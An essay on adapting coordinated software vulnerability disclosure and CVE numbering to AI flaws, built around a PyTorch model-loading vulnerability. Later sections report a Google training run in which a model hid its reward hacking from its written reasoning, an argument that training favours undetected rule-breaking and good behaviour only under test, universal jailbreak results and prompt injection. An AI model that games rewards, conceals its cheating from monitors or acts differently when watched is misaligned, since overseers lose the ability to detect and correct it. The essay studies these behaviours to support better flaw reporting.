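# Software vulnerability disclosure as a model for measuring and fixing AI flaws

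## How software vulnerabilities are reported, numbered and fixed

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual way of handling security defects in software. Someone who finds a defect reports it privately to the maker, the maker gets a period in which to fix it, and then one or both of them publish the details. Public institutions keep records of these defects. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each defect a number, and databases add a severity score and a list of affected versions. Outsiders can use the dates in these records to estimate how long repairs take. AI companies also receive reports of defects in their systems, but through scattered channels that share little information with one another. Many researchers and security organisations would like AI defects to be handled more like software defects.

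People often use *vulnerability* and *flaw* interchangeably, but they have different meanings. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read secret data, make unauthorised changes or take a service offline. For example, a program has a vulnerability if it obeys commands hidden in a file it opens. *Flaw* is a broader term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw in an AI system as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. If a chatbot recommends drug doses that its developer's rules forbid, and nobody has attacked it, it has a flaw that few security engineers would call a vulnerability.

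An *incident* is an event in which the harm, loss or policy violation has already happened. *BC-Breaking Change*, from the developers of PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, cites an attack on large computing clusters by an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance as a demonstration that loading a model file can run hostile code. A vulnerability can sit in a product for years without any incident. The vocabulary is not entirely settled. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and say only that security people use the first word and safety engineers the second.

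### How disclosure came to be coordinated

The oldest institution in the field was created in response to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and hit about 6,000 computers on the internet in November 1988. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), two researchers spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the people at Berkeley and MIT who were trying to stop the worm. One of them, Scherlis, then wrote a memo proposing a permanent team for future incidents. That December, the US defence research agency DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, with a coordination centre (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The centre has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities ever since, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

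Even when there was somewhere to send reports, researchers and vendors disagreed about whether to make them public. Through the 1990s many researchers, tired of vendors who ignored private warnings, posted full details to public mailing lists at once. They argued that users had a right to protect themselves and that only embarrassment made vendors act. Vendors mostly wanted the details kept secret, arguing that anything published helped attackers. Publication does help attackers when users have no fix to install, as CERT/CC's guide acknowledges. But a weakness can also become known when the vendor stays silent. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that adversaries may find the same weakness on their own, and that a finder with nowhere to report it may publish it.

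Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise between vendors and finders. The vendor gets a private period to fix the flaw, and the finder is assured that it will then be published, usually with credit. The arrangement depends on trust between the two sides, which is still in dispute, as is how long the private period should last. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness* (Walshe and Simpson, 2022) drew on 39 survey responses and eight interviews with people who run disclosure programmes. It found much the same fears and problems as earlier studies, above all a heavy load of low-quality reports. To reassure researchers, some organisations offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against those who test in good faith. Some pay for valid reports through a bug bounty.

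### One vulnerability, from discovery to publication

CVE-2025-32434, a vulnerability in the AI software library PyTorch, is an example of this process. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights, which people save to a file and share on public repositories. For years PyTorch opened these files with pickle, a Python module that can run functions named inside the file, so loading a downloaded model could run code written by a stranger. In November 2022 PyTorch introduced a restricted loading mode, "weights only", that was meant to accept only plain data, and its documentation described this mode as safe.

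Ji'an Zhou and Lishuo Song, security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, found that PyTorch's restricted mode for loading saved models was not safe. In the summary of their conference talk, *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (Zhou and Song, 2025), they describe noticing that the mode still supported TorchScript, another PyTorch format for saved models, and working from there until they could run their own code on the victim's machine. According to a later comment in a Fedora Linux bug ticket, PyTorch had no safe way to read one old file format, so it still read such files unsafely even when the user had chosen the restricted mode. The fix added a check that stops this.

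The CERT/CC guide divides the work of disclosure among five roles. The finder identifies the vulnerability and the reporter notifies the vendor; Zhou and Song did both. The vendor, here the PyTorch project, makes or maintains the product. The deployer has to install the fix, and PyTorch is so widely used that its deployers include a vast number of companies, laboratories and individuals. An optional coordinator helps the others act together. Zhou and Song mention no coordinator and reported directly to PyTorch. CERT/CC is most useful as a coordinator when a vendor does not respond or when the same weakness affects many vendors' products. Roles can overlap, and CERT/CC has played all five at one time or another.

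Outsiders mostly cannot see what a vendor does after a report arrives, but the NCSC's toolkit describes the routine it recommends. Staff first try to reproduce the problem from the steps in the report. If they succeed, they judge its severity by a consistent method and assign someone to repair it. Under the toolkit's model policy, the vendor promises to reply within five working days and aims to reach a judgement within ten. The vendor marks a report "closed" once the problem is repaired, but may also close it as a duplicate, as out of scope, or as useful information that it does not intend to act on. Calculating repair times from closing dates therefore requires knowing why each report was closed.

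GitHub, the company that hosts PyTorch's code, then reserved a CVE identifier for the flaw on 8 April 2025, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025). GitHub is a numbering authority, one of more than 530 organisations that may assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. The nonprofit MITRE manages the programme and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) oversees it. CISA's contract with MITRE nearly expired that same month, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A CVE identifier is only a name, but because everyone uses the same one, a researcher in Hangzhou, a Linux distributor and a hospital's IT department can tell that they are talking about the same defect.

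Publication on 18 April took less than an hour. GitHub published its notice at 15:19 UTC, according to the timestamps in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), an open database's copy of the advisory. The CVE record followed at 15:48. At 16:06 CISA added its assessment that there was no known exploitation, that the attack could be automated, and that a successful attacker would gain total control. The entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) appeared at 16:15.

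The NVD, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is separate from the CVE Program. The programme issues an identifier and a short record, and the NVD adds severity scores, a category of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products, which a company's software can check against its own inventory. The NVD's additions for CVE-2025-32434 were incomplete. GitHub had rated the vulnerability 9.3 out of 10, "critical", under version 4.0 of the common scoring system, and NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) repeats that figure but lists the database's own 4.0 assessment as "not yet provided". The NVD did score it 9.8 under the older version 3.1, and that score is preserved in the copy of NVD data at GCVE's *CVE-2025-32434*.

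### From the repair to the user

PyTorch 2.6.0, which fixed the vulnerability, came out on 29 January 2025, 79 days before the vulnerability was announced. The release announcement from PyTorch (2025) included a security item saying that the restricted loading mode would now be the default, but it did not mention that this mode was broken in users' existing copies.

Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 CVEs in Java libraries. Among the 593 for which they could recover every date, a fixed release preceded the NVD entry in about 82% of cases. In the rest, users knew of the vulnerability but had no fix to install for between a few days and more than four months. Releasing a fix before publicizing the vulnerability gives users a head start on attackers, but few use it. Of the 1,677 updates that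 the researchers could date, 85.3% came after the NVD entry. Most updates were routine maintenance; in a sample of the linked discussions, only 7.0% mentioned the vulnerability.

Projects that used a tool to propose new versions automatically took a median of 10.4 days to adopt the fixed release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without the tool. Some of that gap may exist because better-maintained projects are more likely to use such tools. Both medians probably understate the typical delay, because they cover only projects that updated. There were 1,677 observed updates, compared with 44,450 cases of a project being exposed to a vulnerability.

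PyTorch's users had their own reasons to delay upgrading. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, one user who could not move to the new version had tried to apply ten separate code changes to an old one and got a string of errors. The reply was that the vulnerability mattered only to people who load untrusted models, which nobody should do anyway. That is sound advice, but much AI work involves loading other people's models. Upgrading also does not protect everyone. In a survey of 1,426 popular model repositories reported in *PickleBall* (2025), 15.4% held at least one model that the restricted mode cannot load, so users must switch the protection off to load those models.

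Many people get PyTorch through a distributor, where delays could be even longer. Red Hat's security staff opened a ticket for Fedora 42, Hanwate's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025), three days after publication and marked it urgent. The first proposed fix in that ticket dates from 25 December, eight months later. Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* lists fixes for the 2021 release and the newest ones, but as of October 2026 it still lists the 2023 release as vulnerable, with the remark "Minor issue". Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434* states that none of the company's supported products is affected. A score of 9.3 and a rating of "minor" can both be defensible, because the score describes what an attacker could do in a bad case, while the distributor judges how its own users are likely to run the software.

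No wave of attacks seems to have followed. Kaspersky's *Critical vulnerability in PyTorch framework*, written soon after publication, noted that the finder had withheld the detailed method and that there was no evidence of real attacks, but warned that the release of a repair always draws attackers to the problem. For people who could not update, it passed on a mitigation (a measure that reduces the harm without removing the cause), which was to stop using the restricted mode and load models some other way for the time being. In January 2026 a further advisory, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), credited Zhou with another vulnerability in the same protection, which received its own CVE identifier and a repair in version 2.10.0.

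### The figures the practice yields

Records of this kind provide four measures: the count of vulnerabilities, their severity, the time until disclosure and the time until repair. All four are useful, but the PyTorch case shows how much each depends on convention. Two holes in one protection count as two vulnerabilities because each received its own identifier. Severity was 9.3, 9.8 or "minor" depending on who judged it.

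Zhou and Song write that they reported their finding promptly, but they give no date, and neither does the CVE record. A vendor's speed is usually measured from private report to released fix, so it can't be calculated from these records for one of the best-known vulnerabilities in AI software. According to the records, ten days passed between the reservation of the CVE number and publication, and the user's wait ranged from nothing to more than a year and a half.

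*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the outside software that 52 open-source language-model projects rely on. It divides a vulnerability's life into introduction, discovery, repair and disclosure. Half of the vulnerabilities in that software lasted more than 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in Python software generally. The paper describes the 56.2 months as time undisclosed in one place and time undiscovered in another, but its own scheme treats these as different stages, so it is unclear which the figure measures. Of the projects that listed their dependencies in a file, 75.8% included at least one version with a known vulnerability.

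These figures are imperfect, but they let a customer or regulator check a vendor's assurances against a public record. This is the main reason people want them for AI, where comparable records could show outsiders whether anyone is finding and correcting faults in deployed systems, and how fast. Longpre and colleagues observe that billions of people now use general-purpose AI systems, that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, and that the means of reporting and correcting what outsiders find have not kept pace. They consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the security professionals in the group stressed that any reporting form for AI should stay compatible with CVE.

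## How flaws in trained models differ from software bugs

Some defects in AI products are ordinary software bugs, such as the PyTorch vulnerability, which the project fixed by changing the code. Other flaws are in the trained model, where engineers have no faulty line to correct, and the routine of reporting, fixing and publishing works less well for these flaws.

AI flaws fall roughly into three groups. The first is bugs in the code that stores, runs or connects a model, such as the one in PyTorch. The second is safeguard failures, where someone gets a model to give harmful help despite its refusal training or the classifiers around it, usually with a jailbreak. The third is unwanted behaviour in normal use, with no attacker involved, such as a chatbot recommending a forbidden drug dose or a programming model cheating on its task.

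In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) similarly separated reports about infrastructure, reports in which someone manipulates an input to change a model's output, and reports of errors, whether one-off or systematic. These categories can overlap. In their view, prompt injection could count as manipulation or as error, depending on the product. Hidden instructions may do little harm in a basic chatbot, but a chatbot with access to a user's email or calendar needs protection from them.

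### No complete specification

A vulnerability report usually depends on a clear idea of what the program should have done. PyTorch's restricted loading mode did not work as documented, so nobody had to debate whether it was faulty. No such document covers most of what a language model does. The developer states some general rules and trains the model on examples, and users then make requests that nobody foresaw.

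Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that a model's developer has stated, usually in a model card, a document describing the model's purpose and limits. Meta published an extensive card for its Llama 2 model. The French company Mistral published a sparse one for a base model that it expected others to adapt and build into larger systems. The same output could therefore be a reportable flaw in one model and not in the other. Under this definition, a developer can also reduce the number of flaws in its model by claiming less in the documentation.

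*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse when asked. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without a jailbreak. Most people would call that a flaw, and it can count as one under the definition from Longpre and colleagues, which includes violations of implicit policies. With milder subjects, whether compliance is a flaw would depend on how one reads Google's rules, and inspecting the model would not settle the question.

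A model could also acquire a flaw years after release, without any change to its weights, because expectations change. In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat call security vulnerabilities static, because they exist from the moment someone writes the code, and safety hazards dynamic, because society's idea of acceptable output shifts. This contrast is slightly overstated, since encryption that was adequate in the 1980s became a weakness as computers got faster, with no change to the code.

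Some software flaws don't violate a specification either. Pickle, the Python module behind PyTorch's problem, was designed to run functions named in a file. The mistake was using it to load files from untrusted sources. Security teams have handled design flaws like this for decades, so people can still judge reports of AI flaws without a specification, though it is harder.

### No faulty line of code

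Engineers traced the PyTorch vulnerability to the code that handled one old file format. A language model, however, is mostly data with some code, according to Sidhpurwala and colleagues. Its behavior comes from the combined effect of billions of weights, so nobody can open the file and point to the one that makes the model cheat.

Developers can sometimes trace a behaviour to a stage of training. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team attributes Gemini's safety behaviour to supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. That narrows the search, but a stage of training has many effects. To change one behaviour, the developer has to alter the examples, train again and find out what else has changed. Cattell and colleagues list the possible remedies as retraining the model, modifying its architecture or redefining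 its purpose, and warn that a flaw repaired in one version may return in a later one.

In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen, from discovery through to response, if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They examined both learning algorithms and the "model objects" that training produces. The distinction matters for repair because a weakness in an algorithm can affect every model trained with it, while a weakness that comes from one model's data may be confined to that model. They found that academics knew the algorithms' flaws well but had no clear way to communicate them to the people running the systems.

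That was before chatbots were in general use, but the two communities have still not fully merged. In a 2026 Carnegie Mellon University article, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a member of the institute that houses CERT/CC urges AI researchers to learn security practice and change it where necessary. She compares the present stage to the arrival of industrial control systems and cloud computing, which security people also had to learn to handle.

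The cause of prompt injection is hard to remove. PyTorch's restricted mode tried to accept data while refusing commands, but in AI systems the channels for control and data are generally not distinct, as Cisco staff wrote in 2024. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

Ordinary software also has classes of weakness that no single patch can fix. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) has catalogued these classes, rather than individual vulnerabilities, since 2006, and by 2024 it had more than 900 entries. According to Cisco, the July 2024 release added an entry for failing to validate AI output and updated another for recognition systems that handle manipulated inputs badly. But unlike a trained model, each ordinary program in a CWE class has its own faulty code, which its maker can find and correct.

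### Failures in only some tries

Language models usually give varied answers to the same request, so a flaw may appear in one conversation and not in the next. Suppose each try independently has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer. Someone who repeats the request 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong. They would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. The developer's staff may therefore be unable to reproduce a failure shown in an accurate screenshot, and a few clean tries after a repair are weak evidence that it worked.

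The Google DeepMind team's tests produce rates for the same reason. In one test, a model works on an algorithmic problem in an isolated environment, and a script it cannot edit times its solution. An automated rater then estimates the percentage of attempts in which the model cheated. The team also ran such raters over 50,000 anonymised user prompts and warned that many of the cases the raters flagged were probably false positives. A report based on this kind of test has two sources of uncertainty, since both the model and the rater can err.

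Trained models are also expected to make some errors. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a malware detector whose model card lists a false negative rate of 0.1, meaning that it misses one malicious file in ten. If a customer reports that it missed ten out of a hundred malicious files, the detector is working as documented. A reliable method for getting malware past it, however, would be a flaw. Some outputs are unacceptable even once. Someone has to decide whether a reported failure falls within the expected error, and the developer has an interest in saying that it does.

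Programs can fail intermittently too, for instance when two processes reach the same data in the wrong order, but once engineers understand the cause, they can often show that no ordering will trigger the failure again. Owners can also check a program for a known vulnerability without attacking it, for example by seeing whether their copy of PyTorch is older than version 2.6.0. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that this is less true of machine learning, because systems are more likely to be tailored to their users, and recommends that disclosures include working demonstrations. Users of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, often cannot see which version they have.

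### When the symptom disappears

Training can also make a flaw harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026 alongside the model's release, describes one such case. During training, developers reward a model for good results. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns the reward without properly doing the task, which is known as reward hacking, and developers may penalise it. In one of Google's training runs, the penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by leaving the shortcuts out of its written reasoning, even if it kept taking them.

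By the end of the run, the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related words, had fallen by 61%. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. The passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* also reports that features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by roughly the same amount, then the number the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

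If an outsider had reported this flaw, citing passages in which the model discussed gaming its test, Google's staff could have trained the model further, found far fewer such passages and closed the report. But the model would have been cheating more than before. A programmer can make a similar mistake by suppressing an error message without fixing the error, but a colleague can notice this by reading the code. With a model, the visible reasoning may be the best evidence available, and here the training had changed it.

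The run was small, and what it produced was not part of any production model. In a similar Google run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The misplaced penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two runs are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

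The same thing could happen wherever a developer penalises only the violations it detects. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives in such training. In simplified form, training favours breaking a rule if *g* > *p* × *c*, where *g* is the extra reward from breaking it, *p* is the chance that the monitor notices and *c* is the penalty. With a gain of 10, a penalty of 50 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 5, so training favours the violation. Training can also favour behaviour that makes detection less likely. Baum adds that a model able to distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in safety training, in which case a repair could pass the developer's tests but fail in use.

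This is an argument about incentives and does not measure how often models end up this way. Developers can reduce unwanted behaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. Such a drop is good evidence of repair if the testers examined what the models did, but much weaker evidence if they relied on what the models wrote about their actions.

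### How quickly developers can fix a jailbreak

A model or classifier learns from examples which requests to refuse, so the boundary it learns between harmful and harmless requests is approximate. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that better data can make this boundary more accurate but never perfect. If a developer blocks only the reported wording of a jailbreak, close variants will probably still work, but safeguards broad enough to stop every variant will also refuse legitimate requests. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model cautious, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

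Software repairs can also block legitimate uses, as when PyTorch's restricted mode rejects some legitimate models. But an engineer can list exactly which operations that mode permits, while nobody can write a comparable list for a boundary that a model learned in training.

Google has argued against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks on the grounds that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote that statement in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* and disagree with it. They write that developers can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak, and that some methods need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Both work for organisations that do AI safety research, and Gleave's, FAR.AI, tests models for developers. They have seen how companies respond to reports, but they also have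 a professional interest in better reporting channels.

Results from 2026, as recounted by CNAS, show that developers can make jailbreaks rare for a time, but that a new way of finding them can undo much of that advantage. In January, Anthropic reported a defence that had yielded no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, although testers did find narrower ones. The UK AI Security Institute then developed a stronger method of finding jailbreaks. In April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also got past Fable 5's safeguards in single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. These results concern different models and testing methods, so they do not show that the January defence itself failed.

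Google and its critics are largely talking about different jobs. Blocking a class of jailbreak that someone has just reported may take a few examples and little time. Making a model resist classes that nobody has found yet is long-term work and may never be complete. Google is probably right about the second job, but that is a poor reason to turn away reports that would help with the first. Software vendors routinely offer a temporary mitigation while they work on a proper repair, and users are better off as a result. The case for quick fixes would be stronger with figures on how many legitimate requests each fix blocks and how long it keeps working against variants of the jailbreak.

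### Flaws shared between developers

The PyTorch vulnerability affected thousands of organisations because they all ran the same code, and one project could repair that code for all of them. A transferable flaw in a model can affect companies that share no code, plausibly because developers train on overlapping data with similar methods, so their models learn similar boundaries with similar gaps. Each company has to make and test its own repair, and the first to publish may expose the others.

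Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. A technique that works on one company's model is therefore worth trying on another's. The same effort failed on the other two models, which is evidence against assuming that every jailbreak transfers.

Hardware makers have faced a shared flaw of this kind. Spectre, a family of weaknesses announced in January 2018, affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm because all three used designs that execute instructions ahead of time. Software updates reduced the danger but sometimes slowed the chips, and they could not remove the cause from chips that people already owned. Security specialists still coordinated the disclosure and numbered the variants, so the disclosure system can evidently be used for flaws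 that have no clean patch.

### Released weights and hosted models

A developer that releases a model's weights can later publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone switch to it or delete the old one. Installed software has the same problem, as PyTorch's slow updates showed. Updating a model is a bigger step, however, because the new weights may also change behavior unrelated to the flaw, and anyone who has adapted the old model may have to repeat that work. Someone who wants the flaw, for instance to get harmful help, has good reason to keep the old copy. Classifiers on the developer's servers do not protect copies running elsewhere.

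The developer of a hosted model has more control than most software makers because it can change the model or its safeguards for every user at once, without anyone installing anything. This almost eliminates the long wait between a fix's release and its adoption, which accounts for much of the danger in ordinary software. The developer can also withdraw the model. In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak in Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access, which it later restored. PyTorch's maintainers could not have withdrawn version 2.5 from users' computers in the same way.

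This speed makes it harder for outsiders to check the repair. Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model often cannot see its version, and that once the developer changes the model, nobody outside can reproduce the original problem. Online software services have the same weakness, so it comes from hosting rather than from machine learning. A developer could largely fix it by publishing version numbers and keeping old versions available to trusted testers.

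Many of these differences are matters of degree. CERT/CC first listed the difficulties of disclosing vulnerabilities in internet-connected devices. It then concluded that many of them also arise in AI and other networked systems, and labelled each difficulty with the kinds of system it affects most. The properties of AI flaws can be sorted the same way, by the kinds of system in which they are most pronounced.

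| Property | Bugs in the surrounding software | Failures of safeguards | Unwanted behaviour without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full specification to violate | Sometimes, as with pickle | Partly: rules name the forbidden help but not every case | Usually |
| Cause not in a line of code | Rarely | Usually, where the safeguard is learned | Usually |
| Failure in only a share of tries | Occasionally | Often | Often |
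| Several developers affected | Yes, through shared code or designs | Yes, when a jailbreak transfers | Possibly, through similar training |
| Repair blocks legitimate use or misses variants | Sometimes | Often | Often; retraining can also change other behaviour |
| Symptom can vanish while the flaw remains | Sometimes, but engineers can inspect the code | Yes, if the developer blocks only the reported wording | Yes, as in Google's training run |
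| No recall of released copies | Yes, though users can install a fix | Yes, for released weights | Yes, for released weights |
| Developer can change it for all users at once | Only in hosted services | Yes, for hosted models | Yes, for hosted models, though retraining may take time |

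## Giving an AI flaw an identifier

At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a naming programme. Ray Carney of the security vendor Tenable added that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists, but not whether to fix it first. A name is only useful if people agree on where one flaw ends and the next begins, which they can usually settle for software by looking at the code but mostly can't settle for a trained model.

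### The rules for assigning a number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, define a vulnerability as either an exploitable weakness or a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. The second part is very close to Longpre and colleagues' definition of an AI flaw, which isn't limited to security. Much of the argument about AI and CVE is therefore about whether a given policy is a *security* policy. A rule against showing one customer's files to another clearly is, while a developer's rule against recommending drug doses probably isn't.

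The numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities. No authority may base its decision solely on the fact that the product is AI. An authority that still can't decide after an honest effort should assign the number, so that people have a way to discuss the issue.

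Another rule makes AI flaws less likely to get CVE numbers. Getting past a detection or protection technique that is inherently imperfect should not normally count as a vulnerability. For instance, an antivirus program does not get a CVE number when it misses a new virus, because no antivirus program catches everything. The exceptions are techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and techniques whose implementation has a specific vulnerability. This rule, which the programme clarified in the August version, matters a great deal for jailbreaks.

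Authorities count vulnerabilities by asking whether each problem can be fixed independently. If engineers could fix one problem without fixing the other, each is a separate vulnerability and should get its own number. If one problem occurs only when another does, they count as one vulnerability. An authority that can't tell should assign a single number.

Products that share the vulnerable code must share a number, and products that don't should get different numbers. If an authority is unsure whether products share the code, it should also assign different numbers, which is the reverse of the default within a single product. Some products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions or specification. If there is a secure way to use those, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number. Otherwise, one number covers all the affected products.

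A record must also identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected, using details such as the supplier, the product's name, its versions and dates. It should list the versions that contain the fix. If every product in the record exists only as a service on its maker's servers, the authority must add a tag to mark this. A hosted model can therefore, in principle, have a CVE record.

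### Classes of weakness

The rules require each record to state the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably with an entry from the CWE catalogue of weakness classes. A CWE entry relates to a CVE record roughly as a disease relates to one patient's case of it. The entry can describe what causes a weakness and how to fix it, but it isn't enough to determine whether a particular product has that weakness.

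The main CWE entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish the user's input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and the catalogue's editors last changed it in October 2026. In November 2026, 29 CVE records cited it. Each record names a product, while the class itself has no affected versions or fix.

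The class is also narrower than the everyday term "prompt injection". CWE lists that term as a name for the attack, which may succeed because of this weakness or others. According to its guidance, jailbreaks and prompts built from third-party sources that should not have been trusted may have a different root cause. Two people who report "a prompt injection" could therefore be describing different weaknesses, and someone else could report the same weakness as a jailbreak.

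### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

The chip maker NVIDIA set out a detailed argument against numbers for models in 2025. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the CVEs that people propose for models into three kinds:

- bugs in the software that wraps or serves the model, such as insecure session handling, where any number belongs to that software;
- supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or poisoned datasets, which NVIDIA would mostly leave to supply chain security;
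- statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data, picking up biases or responding badly to inputs that someone has crafted to fool the model. NVIDIA argues that this is not a vulnerability under CVE's definition and that application designers have to allow for it.

NVIDIA compares attacks on models to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a search box. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed the commands on.

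NVIDIA would ask two questions about a proposed CVE. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to this model, so that a CVE number would help users find and fix it, rather than an instance of an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA expects the answer to both to be no in almost every case. The one exception it allows is for weights that someone has deliberately backdoored by poisoning the training data, because those are a discrete thing that people can track.

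I think the question about intended function is weaker than it looks.

A jailbroken model applies its parameters as trained, as NVIDIA writes, but a buggy program also carries out its instructions as written. The test should be whether the failure violates a security property. By that test NVIDIA is often right about jailbreaks, since a model that explains something dangerous hasn't exposed anyone's data or taken a service offline. Memorised training data is a harder case, because a model that recites someone's private records on request has breached confidentiality in the ordinary sense. NVIDIA wants to handle this at the system level and names differential privacy as a remedy, but developers usually apply differential privacy during training, so the fix would be in the model's weights.

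Answering the question about uniqueness requires separating a class of attack from its particular cases. Any program written in C can contain a buffer overflow, in which data spills past the memory set aside for it, but the CVE Program still numbers each overflow separately. Models also differ from one another, as the tests of persuasion on extreme topics showed. Recording such differences could help customers choose a model or decide whether to update.

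NVIDIA makes a better argument when it writes that CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses. Flaws in a trained model often have no discrete fix. But developers do block classes of jailbreak after someone reports them, and under the CVE rules a vulnerability should get a number whether or not a fix is available.

SQL injection is also an imperfect comparison because language models lack a method as reliable as the one databases have for keeping untrusted data apart from commands. A database application that ignores that well-known method is clearly at fault. Under the CVE rule on borrowed functions, if there were no secure way to use a model, a single CVE number would cover everything built on it, which is nearly the opposite of NVIDIA's conclusion. NVIDIA could reply that a designer can use the model securely by never letting it read untrusted text while it has access to secrets.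 That is probably true, but this restriction rules out many products people want to build, such as an assistant that reads incoming email.

The exception for backdoored weights fits the rules, which allow but do not require a number for a product that someone has modified to make it malicious. But NVIDIA's reason for the exception also applies to weights with serious accidental flaws. A file of such weights is just as discrete and easy to track as one with a planted backdoor, and users who want to know whether their copy is affected don't much care whether the flaw was intentional.

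A property that all machine learning models share should get one general record, not a CVE record for each model. Separate records stating that crafted inputs can fool each model would help nobody, and participants at the July forum already reported sharply rising workloads and trouble separating useful findings from noise. CERT/CC has published a vulnerability note warning that attackers who can influence the inputs can force misclassifications in any model trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. CERT/CC places that vulnerability in the algorithm. One such note, or one CWE entry, can warn everybody, and CVE numbers can then be kept for failures in particular products that somebody could act on.

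### The CVE Program's search for an answer

*No CVE, no problem?*, Keller's post for the security vendor Zafran, reports that AI and vulnerability specialists formed the CVE AI Working Group in August 2024. That December a member of the CVE Board (2024) urged the programme to define guardrails for AI, warning that outside organisations might otherwise shape CVE's scope. On 8 January the CVE Board (2025) discussed a document the group was drafting, and members broadly agreed to publish a blog post and gather reactions before issuing formal guidance.

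Two weeks later the group told the CVE Board that it had surveyed members on whether they would assign a CVE in specific cases. The minutes describe the results as "surprisingly mixed" and give no figures. The group was also still working out how to distinguish models, systems, architectures and parameters in CVE guidance, so members may have disagreed about cases partly because they had not yet agreed on what the product was.

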